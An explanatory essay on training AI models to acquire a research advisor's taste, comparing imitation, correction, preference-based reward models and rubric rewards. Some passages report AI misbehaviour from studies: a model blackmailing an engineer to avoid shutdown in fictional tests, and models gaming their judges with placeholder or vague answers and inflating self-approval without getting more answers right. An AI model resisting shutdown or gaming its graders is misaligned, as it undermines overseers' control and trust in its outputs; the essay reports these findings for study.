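The simplest way to use a record is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to make the choice the expert made in each recorded situation. But experts avoid many of the situations beginners get into. A researcher who always repeats a surprising run never spends three weeks explaining a fluke, so her records don't show how to recover from that mistake. A model that fails to repeat a run even once may make the mistake and have no example of recovery to copy.

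Suppose a project takes T decisions and the model disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the situations in the expert's records. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the model, working alone, makes at most T²ε more errors than the expert. With T = 50 and ε = 0.02, that is 50² × 0.02 = 50 more errors. Since the project has only 50 decisions, all of them could be wrong, and the limit guarantees nothing.

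A model can be right 98% of the time on the records and wrong every time on its own. This could happen if it always got the first of the 50 decisions wrong and matched the expert on the other 49. Its error rate on the records would be 2%, but working alone, it would take the wrong first step and might never again reach a situation like those in the records. The result is somewhat better if the mistakes are spread out. If the model had a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and one mistake still ruined everything after it, it would get about 19 of the 50 decisions wrong on average.

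In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The learner first trains on the expert's own work and then attempts the task. The expert records what they would have done at each point in the attempt, the learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. An advisor does much the same when a student brings in results from an experiment the advisor would never have run. Polanyi's apprentice learns by watching the master, which is closer to behaviour cloning.

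For DAgger, the limit on extra errors is uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, where u is the most errors that one wrong choice can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, u is about 1, and uTε is about 1 × 50 × 0.02 = 1, or one extra error in the whole project. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as 50, and the limit is no better than for copying. Research includes both kinds of mistake. Choosing the wrong statistical test may take the student an afternoon to fix, but no advisor can rescue a year of patient data collected without a control group.

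The comparison also makes DAgger look a little better than it should, because ε is measured in different situations in the two formulas. For copying, it is the error rate in situations the expert reached, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the learner reached during training. The learner's situations may be messier, so 2% may be harder to achieve.

### When copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) identifies conditions under which copying's disadvantage on long tasks disappears. The expert must always make the same choice in the same situation, and the learner must be capable of representing the expert's way of choosing. Language models already meet the other two conditions, which are that the learner uses the same weights throughout the task and is trained with the logarithmic loss, a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability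 the learner gave to the expert's actual choice.

Under these conditions, the learner's shortfall is at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of complete records, R is the largest total reward available and |Π| is the number of possible ways of choosing that the learner has to tell apart. If every decision in the project counts equally, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T and no longer to T². Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that lets the learner consult the expert along the way can improve on this in general.

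Their proof considers whole projects instead of single decisions. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both face the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a project is therefore the same whichever of them makes the decisions, so the expert's records are enough to estimate it. The model that always gets the first decision wrong would contradict every record, so a learner capable of representing the expert could rule it out after one record.

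An advisor is unlikely to meet the conditions. He may reject an idea because he remembers somebody trying it ten years ago, or because the student looks exhausted, and a model that has only his notes can't represent choices that depend on either. He is probably also inconsistent, like Goldberg's psychologists. When an expert's choices vary, Foster and colleagues show that the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving it can take four times as many records instead of twice as many. Correction doesn't generally avoid this problem either.

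They do describe tasks where interaction helps a lot, though they call their examples somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's opening move follows a very complicated pattern, but a bad opening is easy to fix. A copier has to learn the whole pattern, while a learner who gets corrections can ignore it and learn only how to recover. In another, seeing what the expert would do in a situation the expert never enters would immediately reveal how the expert chooses. The student could do something similar by inventing a survey that her field badly needs and asking her advisor about it. If he turned it down, she could reasonably suspect that he simply dislikes surveys.

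Correction has also done better than copying in an experiment with language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix faults in software, with a larger model as the teacher. At each turn, chance determined whether the teacher or the student acted, and the student acted more often as training went on. The teacher supplied its own choice at every turn, whoever was acting, and the student trained on those choices. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source projects, the results were:

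| Student model | Untrained | Copying the teacher's successful attempts | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Copying provided most of the improvement but stopped helping sooner than DAgger did. On 100 of the tasks, the smaller model peaked at 20% with copying and fell to 19% with more examples, while DAgger raised it to 26%. One condition for copying to be enough is that the student can represent the teacher's way of choosing. These students may not have met it, since they had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion.

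The teacher in this experiment could label every step of every attempt without getting tired, and software tests could show whether each repair worked. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects to labelling each step because many actions can be judged only later and because teachers make mistakes. Its method examines a whole attempt before locating the first error. This seems closer to how advisors work, since an advisor often can't tell that an experiment was a bad idea until he sees the results.

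### Research histories as training data

Models can also learn from records of research by other models. Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, had GPT-5 invent about 500 machine-learning tasks and attempt each of them many times. They kept about 34,000 attempts with at least one successful submission and fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models to imitate them. They tested the models on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks in which an agent has 50 rounds to improve on a basic solution. The 4-billion-parameter model's overall score was 9% higher than before fine-tuning, and the 8-billion-parameter model's was 12% higher.

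This shows that training on a record of research can improve a model's own research, at least on tasks with a score. But the training tasks had the same format as the benchmark, and Cai and Behl acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the format rather than greater skill. They also didn't compare GPT-5 with another teacher, so the small models may have benefited from seeing many practice problems without learning anything particular to GPT-5's judgment. The small models also had no examples of how to solve problems that GPT-5 couldn't.

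Records of human research are harder to find. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, looked for them in Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their code. They started with about 15,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference and kept those whose code had a long enough history from before publication. A language model grouped the small changes in each history into research decisions, such as adding a baseline or replacing part of a method. Only about 4% of the papers had a usable history, but these 599 projects contained 13,271 decisions. The researchers on those projects later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of the decisions, including some that the finished papers don't mention.

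To test whether these histories were useful, Gong, Gu and colleagues asked a model to predict a project's next decision from its first one, two or three. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4, with up to two points for acting on the same part of the project as the researchers and two for doing the same kind of thing to it. Some versions of the model also received written lessons that Claude Opus 5 had drawn from 19 other projects. These are the averages over the three lengths of history:

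| Help given to the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Lessons from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons from histories with the decisions in random order | 1.35 |
| Lessons from histories in their real order | 1.62 |

This is some of the best evidence that records of work in progress contain information about research that papers don't. The order of the decisions also seems to matter, perhaps because a good next step depends on what the researchers have just found. The lessons from finished papers helped when the model was given only one earlier decision, but made its predictions slightly worse when it was given two or three.

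Gong, Gu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model on the histories. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.20, and reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the researchers' next decision raised this to 1.51. But the model earned as much for predicting an idea the researchers spent a month on and then dropped as for predicting one that worked. A Git history also doesn't show whether a decision came from the student who wrote the code or from her advisor, so a model trained on it learns from both without distinguishing them.

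In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used records of human work to find out what AI agents were doing wrong. They collected 4,465 records of people working on competitions at Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the best predictive model. On seven of these competitions, they compared people with two agents, OpenAI's Codex and MLEvolve, both running on a small OpenAI model. People changed direction in 25% of their revisions, for example by switching to a different kind of model or a new way of checking results, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. The best human competitors also went back to approaches they had set aside, and 78% of the time they ended up with a better score than the version they returned to. Codex did this once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

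Yan and colleagues then wrote about a thousand tokens of advice based on what people did and gave it to Codex every half hour. Its scores improved in five of the seven competitions and stayed about the same in the other two. Reminders without the advice didn't help. The advice brought some of Codex's habits close to the human level, but Codex took other parts of it too far. Warned against relying on a single test split, for example, it stopped using one altogether, although top competitors still used one about a quarter of the time. Codex had been given maxims without the experience to know when they applied, a problem Polanyi would have recognised.

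Records of writing are more detailed than records of code, but they contain less about research judgment. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged about 62,000 edits by ten graduate students while they wrote five computer science papers over four months, and classified each edit by its purpose. More than half of the edits produced new text, 7% noted down ideas and 0.7% corrected the science.

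They then fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on these edits and had it revise the abstracts of award-winning papers 100 times each. It moved between planning, writing and revising more like the students, while the untrained model mostly stuck to one activity. But it had not gained the students' ability to improve a paper. Its edits matched their stated purpose only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for the untrained model, and the human judges found its writing less fluent and coherent.

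### Comments and conversations

Peer review is the largest public collection of comments on research and responses to them. *ActReview* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 pairs of reviewer criticisms and author replies, on the theory that the reply shows how the problem could be addressed. The model's suggestions were more practical and better grounded in the paper than those of earlier specialised models, though human evaluators found weaknesses in its technical accuracy. *FirstPass* (2026) uses 3,668 exchanges from *Nature Communications* that each follow a paper through several rounds of review.

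These exchanges resemble supervision, but authors have a strong reason to agree with reviewers whether or not the reviewers are right. *AutoSupervision* (2026) also points out that existing collections mostly don't track whether authors successfully worked the feedback into the paper. Some training data fills the gaps with invented material. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct the steps that might have led to each human review, and *XtraGPT* (2025) trains on revisions generated from a list of 20 criteria for good papers. A model can learn useful things from such data, but it can't recover what a particular reviewer or advisor was thinking.

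No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on records of doctoral supervision and tests whether its research judgment improves. Despite its title, *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) concerns general academic advising, and another model wrote all 2,676 of its conversations.

The closest attempt is *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025), which fine-tuned models on transcripts of real mentoring sessions. Perczel and colleagues had access to more than 100,000 hours of sessions from Polygence, a company that pairs students with mentors who hold or are working towards advanced degrees. The projects usually last four to six months, and the mentors spend part of that time helping students choose a topic and plan the work. The fine-tuned tutor let students talk roughly twice as much, asked fewer questions at once, and found out more about a student's background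 before giving advice.

These are good habits in a teacher, but Perczel and colleagues didn't test whether the model could tell a promising project from a poor one. They also removed details such as academic expertise and personal opinions from the transcripts to protect the mentors' privacy. An advisor's view that a survey is "just a table" is a personal opinion, so the same precautions would remove much of what a model needs to learn his taste.

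### Obstacles to using an advisor's records

Privacy is harder to protect in a doctoral laboratory than on a tutoring platform, because a few details about a project can often identify everyone involved. The records would include the student's mistakes and unpublished ideas, and whatever her advisor says about his colleagues' work. She might also find it hard to refuse consent when the person asking will write her recommendation letters. Le and colleagues suspect that privacy worries kept people out of their much smaller study, which included no senior researchers.

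Even willing participants leave a lot unrecorded. Le and colleagues' software missed any planning that students did on paper or in conversation, and Yan and colleagues couldn't see what competitors tried on their own computers. A laboratory could record all its meetings, but people may be less frank if they know a model will learn from what they say. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an advisor who doesn't object to an agent's experiment may approve of it or may not have looked.

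One advisor produces few records by the standards of machine learning. If he supervises 20 students during his career and each brings him 720 ideas, as in the earlier example, he gives 14,400 verdicts. Tong and colleagues trained on 50 times as many pairs of papers. At ten projects per student, his verdicts would lead to only 200 finished projects. Pooling the records of many advisors would provide more data but also mix tastes that may conflict.

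The results of those projects would come too late to help much. By the time researchers in the field had agreed on their value, the laboratory would have replaced the model it meant to train, though it could still use the records to train a newer one.

Correcting a model as it works would avoid some of these problems, because an agent can log everything it does and doesn't need privacy from its advisor. But it would take a lot of the advisor's time. The number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions in a project. If a project with 50 decisions needed 50 rounds, and the agent completed one project in each round, the advisor would have to label 2,500 decisions. At three a week, the rate at which he judges the student's ideas, that would take about 17 years.

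Agents can work much faster than the student, so the advisor wouldn't have to wait for them. At ten minutes a decision, he could finish in about 420 hours. Meeting a student for an hour a week takes about 240 hours over five years, so teaching the model would take nearly as much of his time as advising two PhD students, and the model could then be copied.

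## Can a model learn from an expert's preferences and criticism?

An advisor who can't spare hundreds of hours to label every decision for a model could spend much less time reading pairs of proposals and saying which is better, as he already does for his students. Adding his reasons would take longer, so it is worth doing only if a model learns more from them.

### From verdicts to scores

Most methods of learning from such choices start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every proposal a score and assumes that the advisor's choice becomes more predictable as the gap between two scores grows. If proposals A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that he prefers A is

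P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose a partly trained model gives the student's Portuguese experiment a score of 1.5, the doubt training 0.5 and the survey 0. The loss, which is the penalty used in training, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the advisor's actual choice.

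| Pair | Gap in scores | Chance he prefers the first | Loss if he does | Loss if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese experiment or survey | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Portuguese experiment or doubt training | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Doubt training or survey | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Each verdict changes the two scores in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had assigned to that verdict. If the advisor prefers the doubt training to the survey, as the model predicted, 1 − p is 0.38. If he prefers the survey, it is 0.62, and the scores move in the opposite direction. A verdict that the model had predicted with near certainty changes the scores very little.

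The reward model is a language model that takes a proposal as input and produces a score, because storing scores for three proposals would not help score a fourth. Training on each verdict also changes how the model scores other proposals.

The size of a gap also reflects the advisor's consistency. If he prefers A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The odds multiply along a chain, so if he also prefers B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts he will prefer A to C by 6 to 1. People don't always behave like this. An advisor who compares one pair on importance and the next on feasibility might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that.

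Once the reward model can predict his verdicts, developers freeze it and train a second model to produce ideas that score highly. Even a reward model that ranks ordinary proposals well can be a poor guide once another model has trained against it, giving high scores to ideas the advisor wouldn't like. *TIGER* guards against this in two ways. A separate model first rewrites each idea in plain language, so that persuasive wording can't raise its score. Another model deducts points for faults such as invented gaps in the literature, repackaged earlier work and impractical plans. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the ratings that defined good taste. In 69 of 76 comparisons, Terra preferred the full system's ideas to those of a version trained without the deductions.

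### One advisor or many

A laboratory could collect verdicts from one advisor or pool them from several. Suppose ten advisors compare the survey with the doubt training, and five prefer each. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(5/5) = 0, so the pooled model scores them equally. An even split produced by coin tosses would give the same result. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem with chatbot users, some of whom like formal answers while others like casual ones.

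But if nine of the ten advisors prefer the Portuguese experiment to the survey, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the pooled model has learned a preference most of them share. Pooling also cancels out individual inconsistency, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, and provides far more data than one person can.

*TIGER* gives some idea of how much worse a reward model predicts a researcher's preferences when it is trained on someone else's ratings. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas written by language models, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas. The table shows how often reward models trained on each set of ratings ranked two ideas in the same order as each researcher did.

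| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Most of what predicted one researcher's preferences also predicted the other's. Training a reward model on a researcher's own preferences instead of the other's improved its predictions by only two points in one case and five in the other. Even these gains may be overestimates, because the training procedure kept the version of each model that best predicted its own rater on the same 80 requests used to calculate them. The two researchers also seem to have worked in the same laboratory, so the preferences of researchers who don't know each other might be less similar.

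Ratings from language models were a much worse substitute. Part of the difference may come from the input format, because the reward models trained on those ratings also took a literature review as input. Still, a laboratory that trained a model on a chatbot's ratings instead of its advisor's would probably teach it a different taste.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a compromise between pooling everyone's verdicts and starting afresh with each person. The models learn a set of qualities from everybody and then a personal weight for each quality, so a new person has to supply only enough verdicts to set the weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar design and reports adapting a reward model to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs.

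Fan and colleagues tried this with research taste, using 15 comparisons from each of their seven quantum researchers. Their score gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about, and counts an answer only if it stays the same when the two options are swapped. Their model of the field's preferences scored 0.680 without any personal data and 0.693 with the 15 comparisons. The researchers judged only 70 test pairs between them, so the gain is equivalent to about one more correct answer. Fifteen comparisons added very little on average, though they may be enough to reveal a strong and unusual preference.

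### Nearly seven thousand scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection of expert verdicts on AI-generated ideas for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited the scientists who wrote them to judge ideas derived from their own papers. A language model first extracted each paper's question and hypotheses. Then 26 language models, given only the question and its background, proposed their own hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these, chosen to differ as much as possible, from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

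Language models that rated the same ideas with the same instructions agreed only weakly with the scientists, with no correlation above 0.35 on any measure. The models gave most ideas similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) also found that when models ranked proposals for the same research question, they agreed with a panel of human reviewers less than individual reviewers did. The models came closest to human judgments on clarity and had more trouble with novelty and feasibility.

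Bao and colleagues then used the ratings to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, as a reward model. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss with one change:

loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B − λm)

Here A is the preferred idea, m is the difference between the scientist's two ratings, and λ controls how much that difference matters. A scientist who rates two ideas 8 and 3 has a stronger preference than one who rates them 6 and 5, so the extra term requires a wider gap in the scores for the stronger preference. The term helped in biology, but the best value of λ for medicine was zero.

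They also had to avoid giving the model too many pairs. A ranked list of five ideas makes ten pairs, but the four pairs of neighbouring ideas imply the other six, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. With all ten, the model reached nearly 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new pairs, so they used only the four neighbouring pairs from each list.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
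|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, asked which idea is better | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| The same model, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| A leading general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 27%, equal to about 14 percentage points on average, over leading models that score each idea separately. The advantage over o4-mini is much smaller when o4-mini is asked which idea is better, although its answers then changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question. o4-mini is also old by now, and newer models might do better.

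The reward models also did better than human reviewers at 46 conferences, who agreed with one another on 61% of comparisons. That figure is only a rough benchmark, because the reviewers were judging finished submissions by strangers. Nobody asked a scientist to read another scientist's paper and predict how that person would rate ideas.

The results also show that pooling data across fields can help when a field has little of its own. In chemistry, which supplied little data, a model trained only on chemists predicted their feasibility ratings 48% of the time, compared with 59% for a model trained on all four fields. Biology supplied most of the data, and there the specialised model predicted novelty ratings better than the pooled one, 69% to 63%. Pooling would probably also help a model learn from an advisor with few recorded verdicts.

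### Ideas like their own

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own papers. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a score where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. Among the five ideas each scientist rated, they rated an idea that scored 0.1 higher about a third of a point more likely to be true and a third of a point less novel. They were also about 0.13 points more willing to adopt it, even after the analysis accounted for their ratings of its quality.

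Some of this may be good judgment. A biologist who has worked on a problem for years has probably seen evidence for her own hypothesis, and ideas near it may be more likely to be true. But the extra willingness to adopt such ideas looks more like attachment.

A reward model could easily exploit this pattern. Bao and colleagues included each scientist's hypotheses in the model's prompt to represent that scientist's point of view. The model could then predict many ratings from how close each idea was to those hypotheses, rating close ideas as probable and distant ones as novel, even if it had learned little biology. Training the same model without the hypotheses would show how much of its accuracy comes from this shortcut.

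If the advisor's verdicts contain the same bias, a model that learns to win his approval will repeat his own ideas to him. It might also favor safe ideas over novel ones. When scientists decided whether to adopt an idea, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty.

The advisor could reduce this problem by judging separately whether a proposal is good and whether he would like to work on it. He could also judge proposals from neighbouring fields, where he has no hypotheses of his own to defend.

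### Do reasons teach more than verdicts?

A verdict on two proposals carries at most one bit of information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing criticism to a number discards most of what it contains. The student would learn much less from "The Portuguese one is better" than from being told that doubtful text also differs from other text in subject and style, which she could apply to any experiment comparing two kinds of training data.

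*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) tested learning from criticism on reasoning tasks. After the model's first answer, it received either a judge's written critique or a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Training with critiques worked better. However, the critiques improved the model's first attempts only when an extra training step taught it to start with the answer it would have given after criticism. Without that step, the two kinds of feedback produced similar results. The tasks also had right answers, which made the judge's reasons easier to trust than an advisor's.

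The best evidence on research plans comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). Its method imitates apprenticeship, in which an advisor sets a goal and criticises the plan before anyone runs an experiment. A language model extracted a research goal and a list of ten things a good plan would need from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and a plan for it had to include, among other things, a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions.

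The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy, which also saw the list, checked the plan against each item. An item passed only if the relevant part of the plan met all seven general requirements, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items that passed. A model that can't write a good plan may still be able to check one against a good list, so it can learn from its own grading.

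Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. The plans covered 100 new goals, and three experts judged each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated it 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the earlier plan. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and would lead to better results, but found them more feasible only 36% of the time and clearer only 44% of the time. The model had learned to cover everything, as first-year students often do in their proposals.

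The grader was part of the problem. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The stronger model also judged that the plans were becoming less economical. Goel and colleagues used the version of the trained model from step 100.

They ran further tests on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 checking the lists:

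| Training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating model solutions based on the papers | 3.4% |
| Rewards from the general rules alone | 20.9% |
| Rewards from the specific lists alone | 19.8% |
| Rewards from both | 29.7% |

Imitation failed, but the solutions being imitated were poor. Another language model had written them, often vaguely, and they satisfied only 24.1% of the items. The comparison between kinds of reward is more informative, although it favours the specific lists because the test used lists of the same kind.

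This method teaches experimental design, but people still choose the problem. It also doesn't quite show that a model learns from reasons. During training, the model received only the share of list items it had satisfied, not the lists themselves, so the reasons helped by producing a better score.

### Teaching reasons directly

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reasons for good behaviour, though they studied conduct rather than research. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

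They then tried examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test, since the AI had no decision to make. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The advice also generalised better, with the best result on a separate, broader assessment of behaviour.

If taste worked the same way, a model could learn to choose its own experiments by explaining what was wrong with other people's, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. The advice followed Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, and no advisor has such a document for research taste. The examples with reasons were probably better in other ways too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the statement more closely, misbehaviour was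 19%, so lower-quality advice achieved almost nothing.

Other results on research judgment are less encouraging. In Gong and colleagues' study, plain fine-tuning beat training with written reasoning, and in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, examples of researchers' verdicts and comments helped only some models. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 summarise each researcher's 15 choices as a written profile before predicting new ones. It scored 0.481, almost the same as with the choices themselves in its prompt (0.479) and far below the fitted weights (0.693). Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because fitted weights always give the same answer whichever order the options appear in, and a prompted model may not. The value of a written profile also depends on the model using it. With Claude Opus 5, the profile reached 0.634, close to the 0.664 of the fitted weights.

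These failures mostly involve reasons a model made up. Gong and colleagues rewarded a model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.5 had to guess why each researcher made their choice. Only Baig and colleagues used the experts' own comments, and their benchmark is too small to detect a modest benefit. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model on the same verdicts from one advisor, and give only one copy the advisor's reasons.

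### What the advisor would have to provide

Until someone runs that comparison, the safest plan is to collect many verdicts and a smaller number of good critiques. A few dozen verdicts might adjust a model that already reflects what the field values, but the quantum researchers' results suggest that the improvement would be small. The reward models in *TIGER* that agreed with their researchers 77% to 80% of the time each learned from 1,600 ratings. An expert who took a minute per rating, as the student's advisor does, would need about 27 hours to provide that many.

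The expert could use the time better by concentrating on pairs to which the reward model assigns nearly even odds, because their verdicts change its scores more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of the update is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the verdict. That factor is 0.05 for a verdict given a 95% chance and 0.5 for a verdict on an even pair. The expert's judgment is least reliable on close pairs, though, so he should see some of them twice.

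The expert should critique the cases where the model failed to predict his verdict, because those show what it hasn't learned about his taste. Two hundred critiques at ten minutes each would take another 33 hours, bringing the total to about 60, but 200 is a guess, since no study has measured how many would be enough. At 150 words each, they would come to roughly 40,000 tokens, little more than 1% of the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used. A model would have to write the remaining examples from his critiques, as Claude did from Anthropic's statement. He would need to check a sample of them, because the model might fill the gaps with its own taste, which, judging by *TIGER*, could be quite different from his.

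He could also correct a model's draft lists of requirements for experimental design. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study considered 84% of the drafted items necessary, so he would have to strike out or rewrite about one in six. His most useful additions would be requirements that papers seldom mention, such as matching the doubtful text to the other text in subject and style.

This assumes that the expert can give reasons, but he shrugged when the student asked for them. A narrower question might get more out of him, as it did with the nurses who could explain their hunches only when interviewers asked about particular infants. He says the survey is "just a table" when asked why it is a bad idea, but if asked what would make him approve it, he might say he would want to know who would use it to choose a model.

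## Does learning to judge research lead to proposing good research?

A model that has learned to judge proposals as well as the student's advisor does would pick the Portuguese experiment from her three proposals. But the student had to think of that experiment before anyone could pick it, and she couldn't have learned how to do that from a verdict on three finished proposals.

A judge chooses from a short list, while a proposer has to search everything somebody could study, most of which isn't worth studying. Small errors of judgment are therefore much more serious for the proposer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. If the judge had to pick the better of one good idea and one bad one, guessing when it approved both or neither, it would be right more than 92% of the time. If it screened all 1,000, it would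 approve nine good ideas and about 50 bad ones.

Training a proposer against this judge would probably raise the 5% error rate, because the proposer would learn to write the kinds of bad ideas the judge approves.

### A tournament of ideas

Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a highly cited paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up. The model writes several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate,

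rᵢ = wᵢ / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas and wᵢ is how many of the others idea i beats. Eight ideas make 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The judge never has to say how good an idea is in absolute terms, which is hard to do. But since every comparison has one winner, the average reward is always one half, so it can't show the model that all eight ideas were poor.

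Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter version of their model on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025. The trained version beat the untrained one 81.5% of the time on other papers from those months and 83.0% of the time on papers from later in the year. Training also raised its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 30.3% to 54.2%, though it still lost to Gemini more often than it won.

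Those three models were also the graders, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The results therefore show that training moved the ideas towards what language models rate as promising. Much of that movement didn't depend on citations, because when Tong and colleagues used a judge that was not trained on them, the trained proposer still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations raised that win rate by 8.5 points, and by 12.5 points on the later papers.

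*TIGER* did use human judges. Its two PhD researchers each compared 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from the model trained on that researcher's taste and one from GPT-4.1, a much older and larger model. One researcher preferred the personalised model's idea in 19 pairs, and the other researcher preferred it in 17. The total is 36 out of 60, and chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 8% of the time.

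Another comparison in *TIGER* bears on whether a good judge can make up for a weak proposer. The untrained model wrote eight ideas for each request, and the reward model picked one. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose taste the reward model had learned, preferred the trained model's idea to the picked one in 60 of 76 cases. It also preferred the trained model's idea 60 times when the untrained model wrote only one idea, so choosing among eight seems not to have helped. Training the proposer helped much more, but its training also included the separate deductions for poor quality, and without them it did very badly.

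### When a proposer learns the judge's mistakes

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a model research questions from published papers and rewarded it when a judge decided that its proposed idea matched the paper's abstract, which only the judge could see. During training, the model began to exploit the judge by submitting placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of ideas. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own idea matched the abstract well, and gave full marks.

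The model also learned to write very long ideas and very vague ones. After trying more than fifty prompts for the judge, Salimi and colleagues replaced it with two models that debate each idea and a third that decides. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, all of the ideas the new system rewarded deserved it, compared with 85% of those the original judge rewarded. But they had also used these examples to choose between designs, and the examples came from earlier training runs. A model training against the new system could find weaknesses that those examples don't reveal.

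Exploitation of a judge is harder to notice when the output looks normal. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured it on school mathematics problems, where the judge could be checked against a hidden answer key. A model answered the problems without writing out its working, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that judges of mathematics are easy to exploit, and that the wrong answers they accepted were ordinary wrong solutions.

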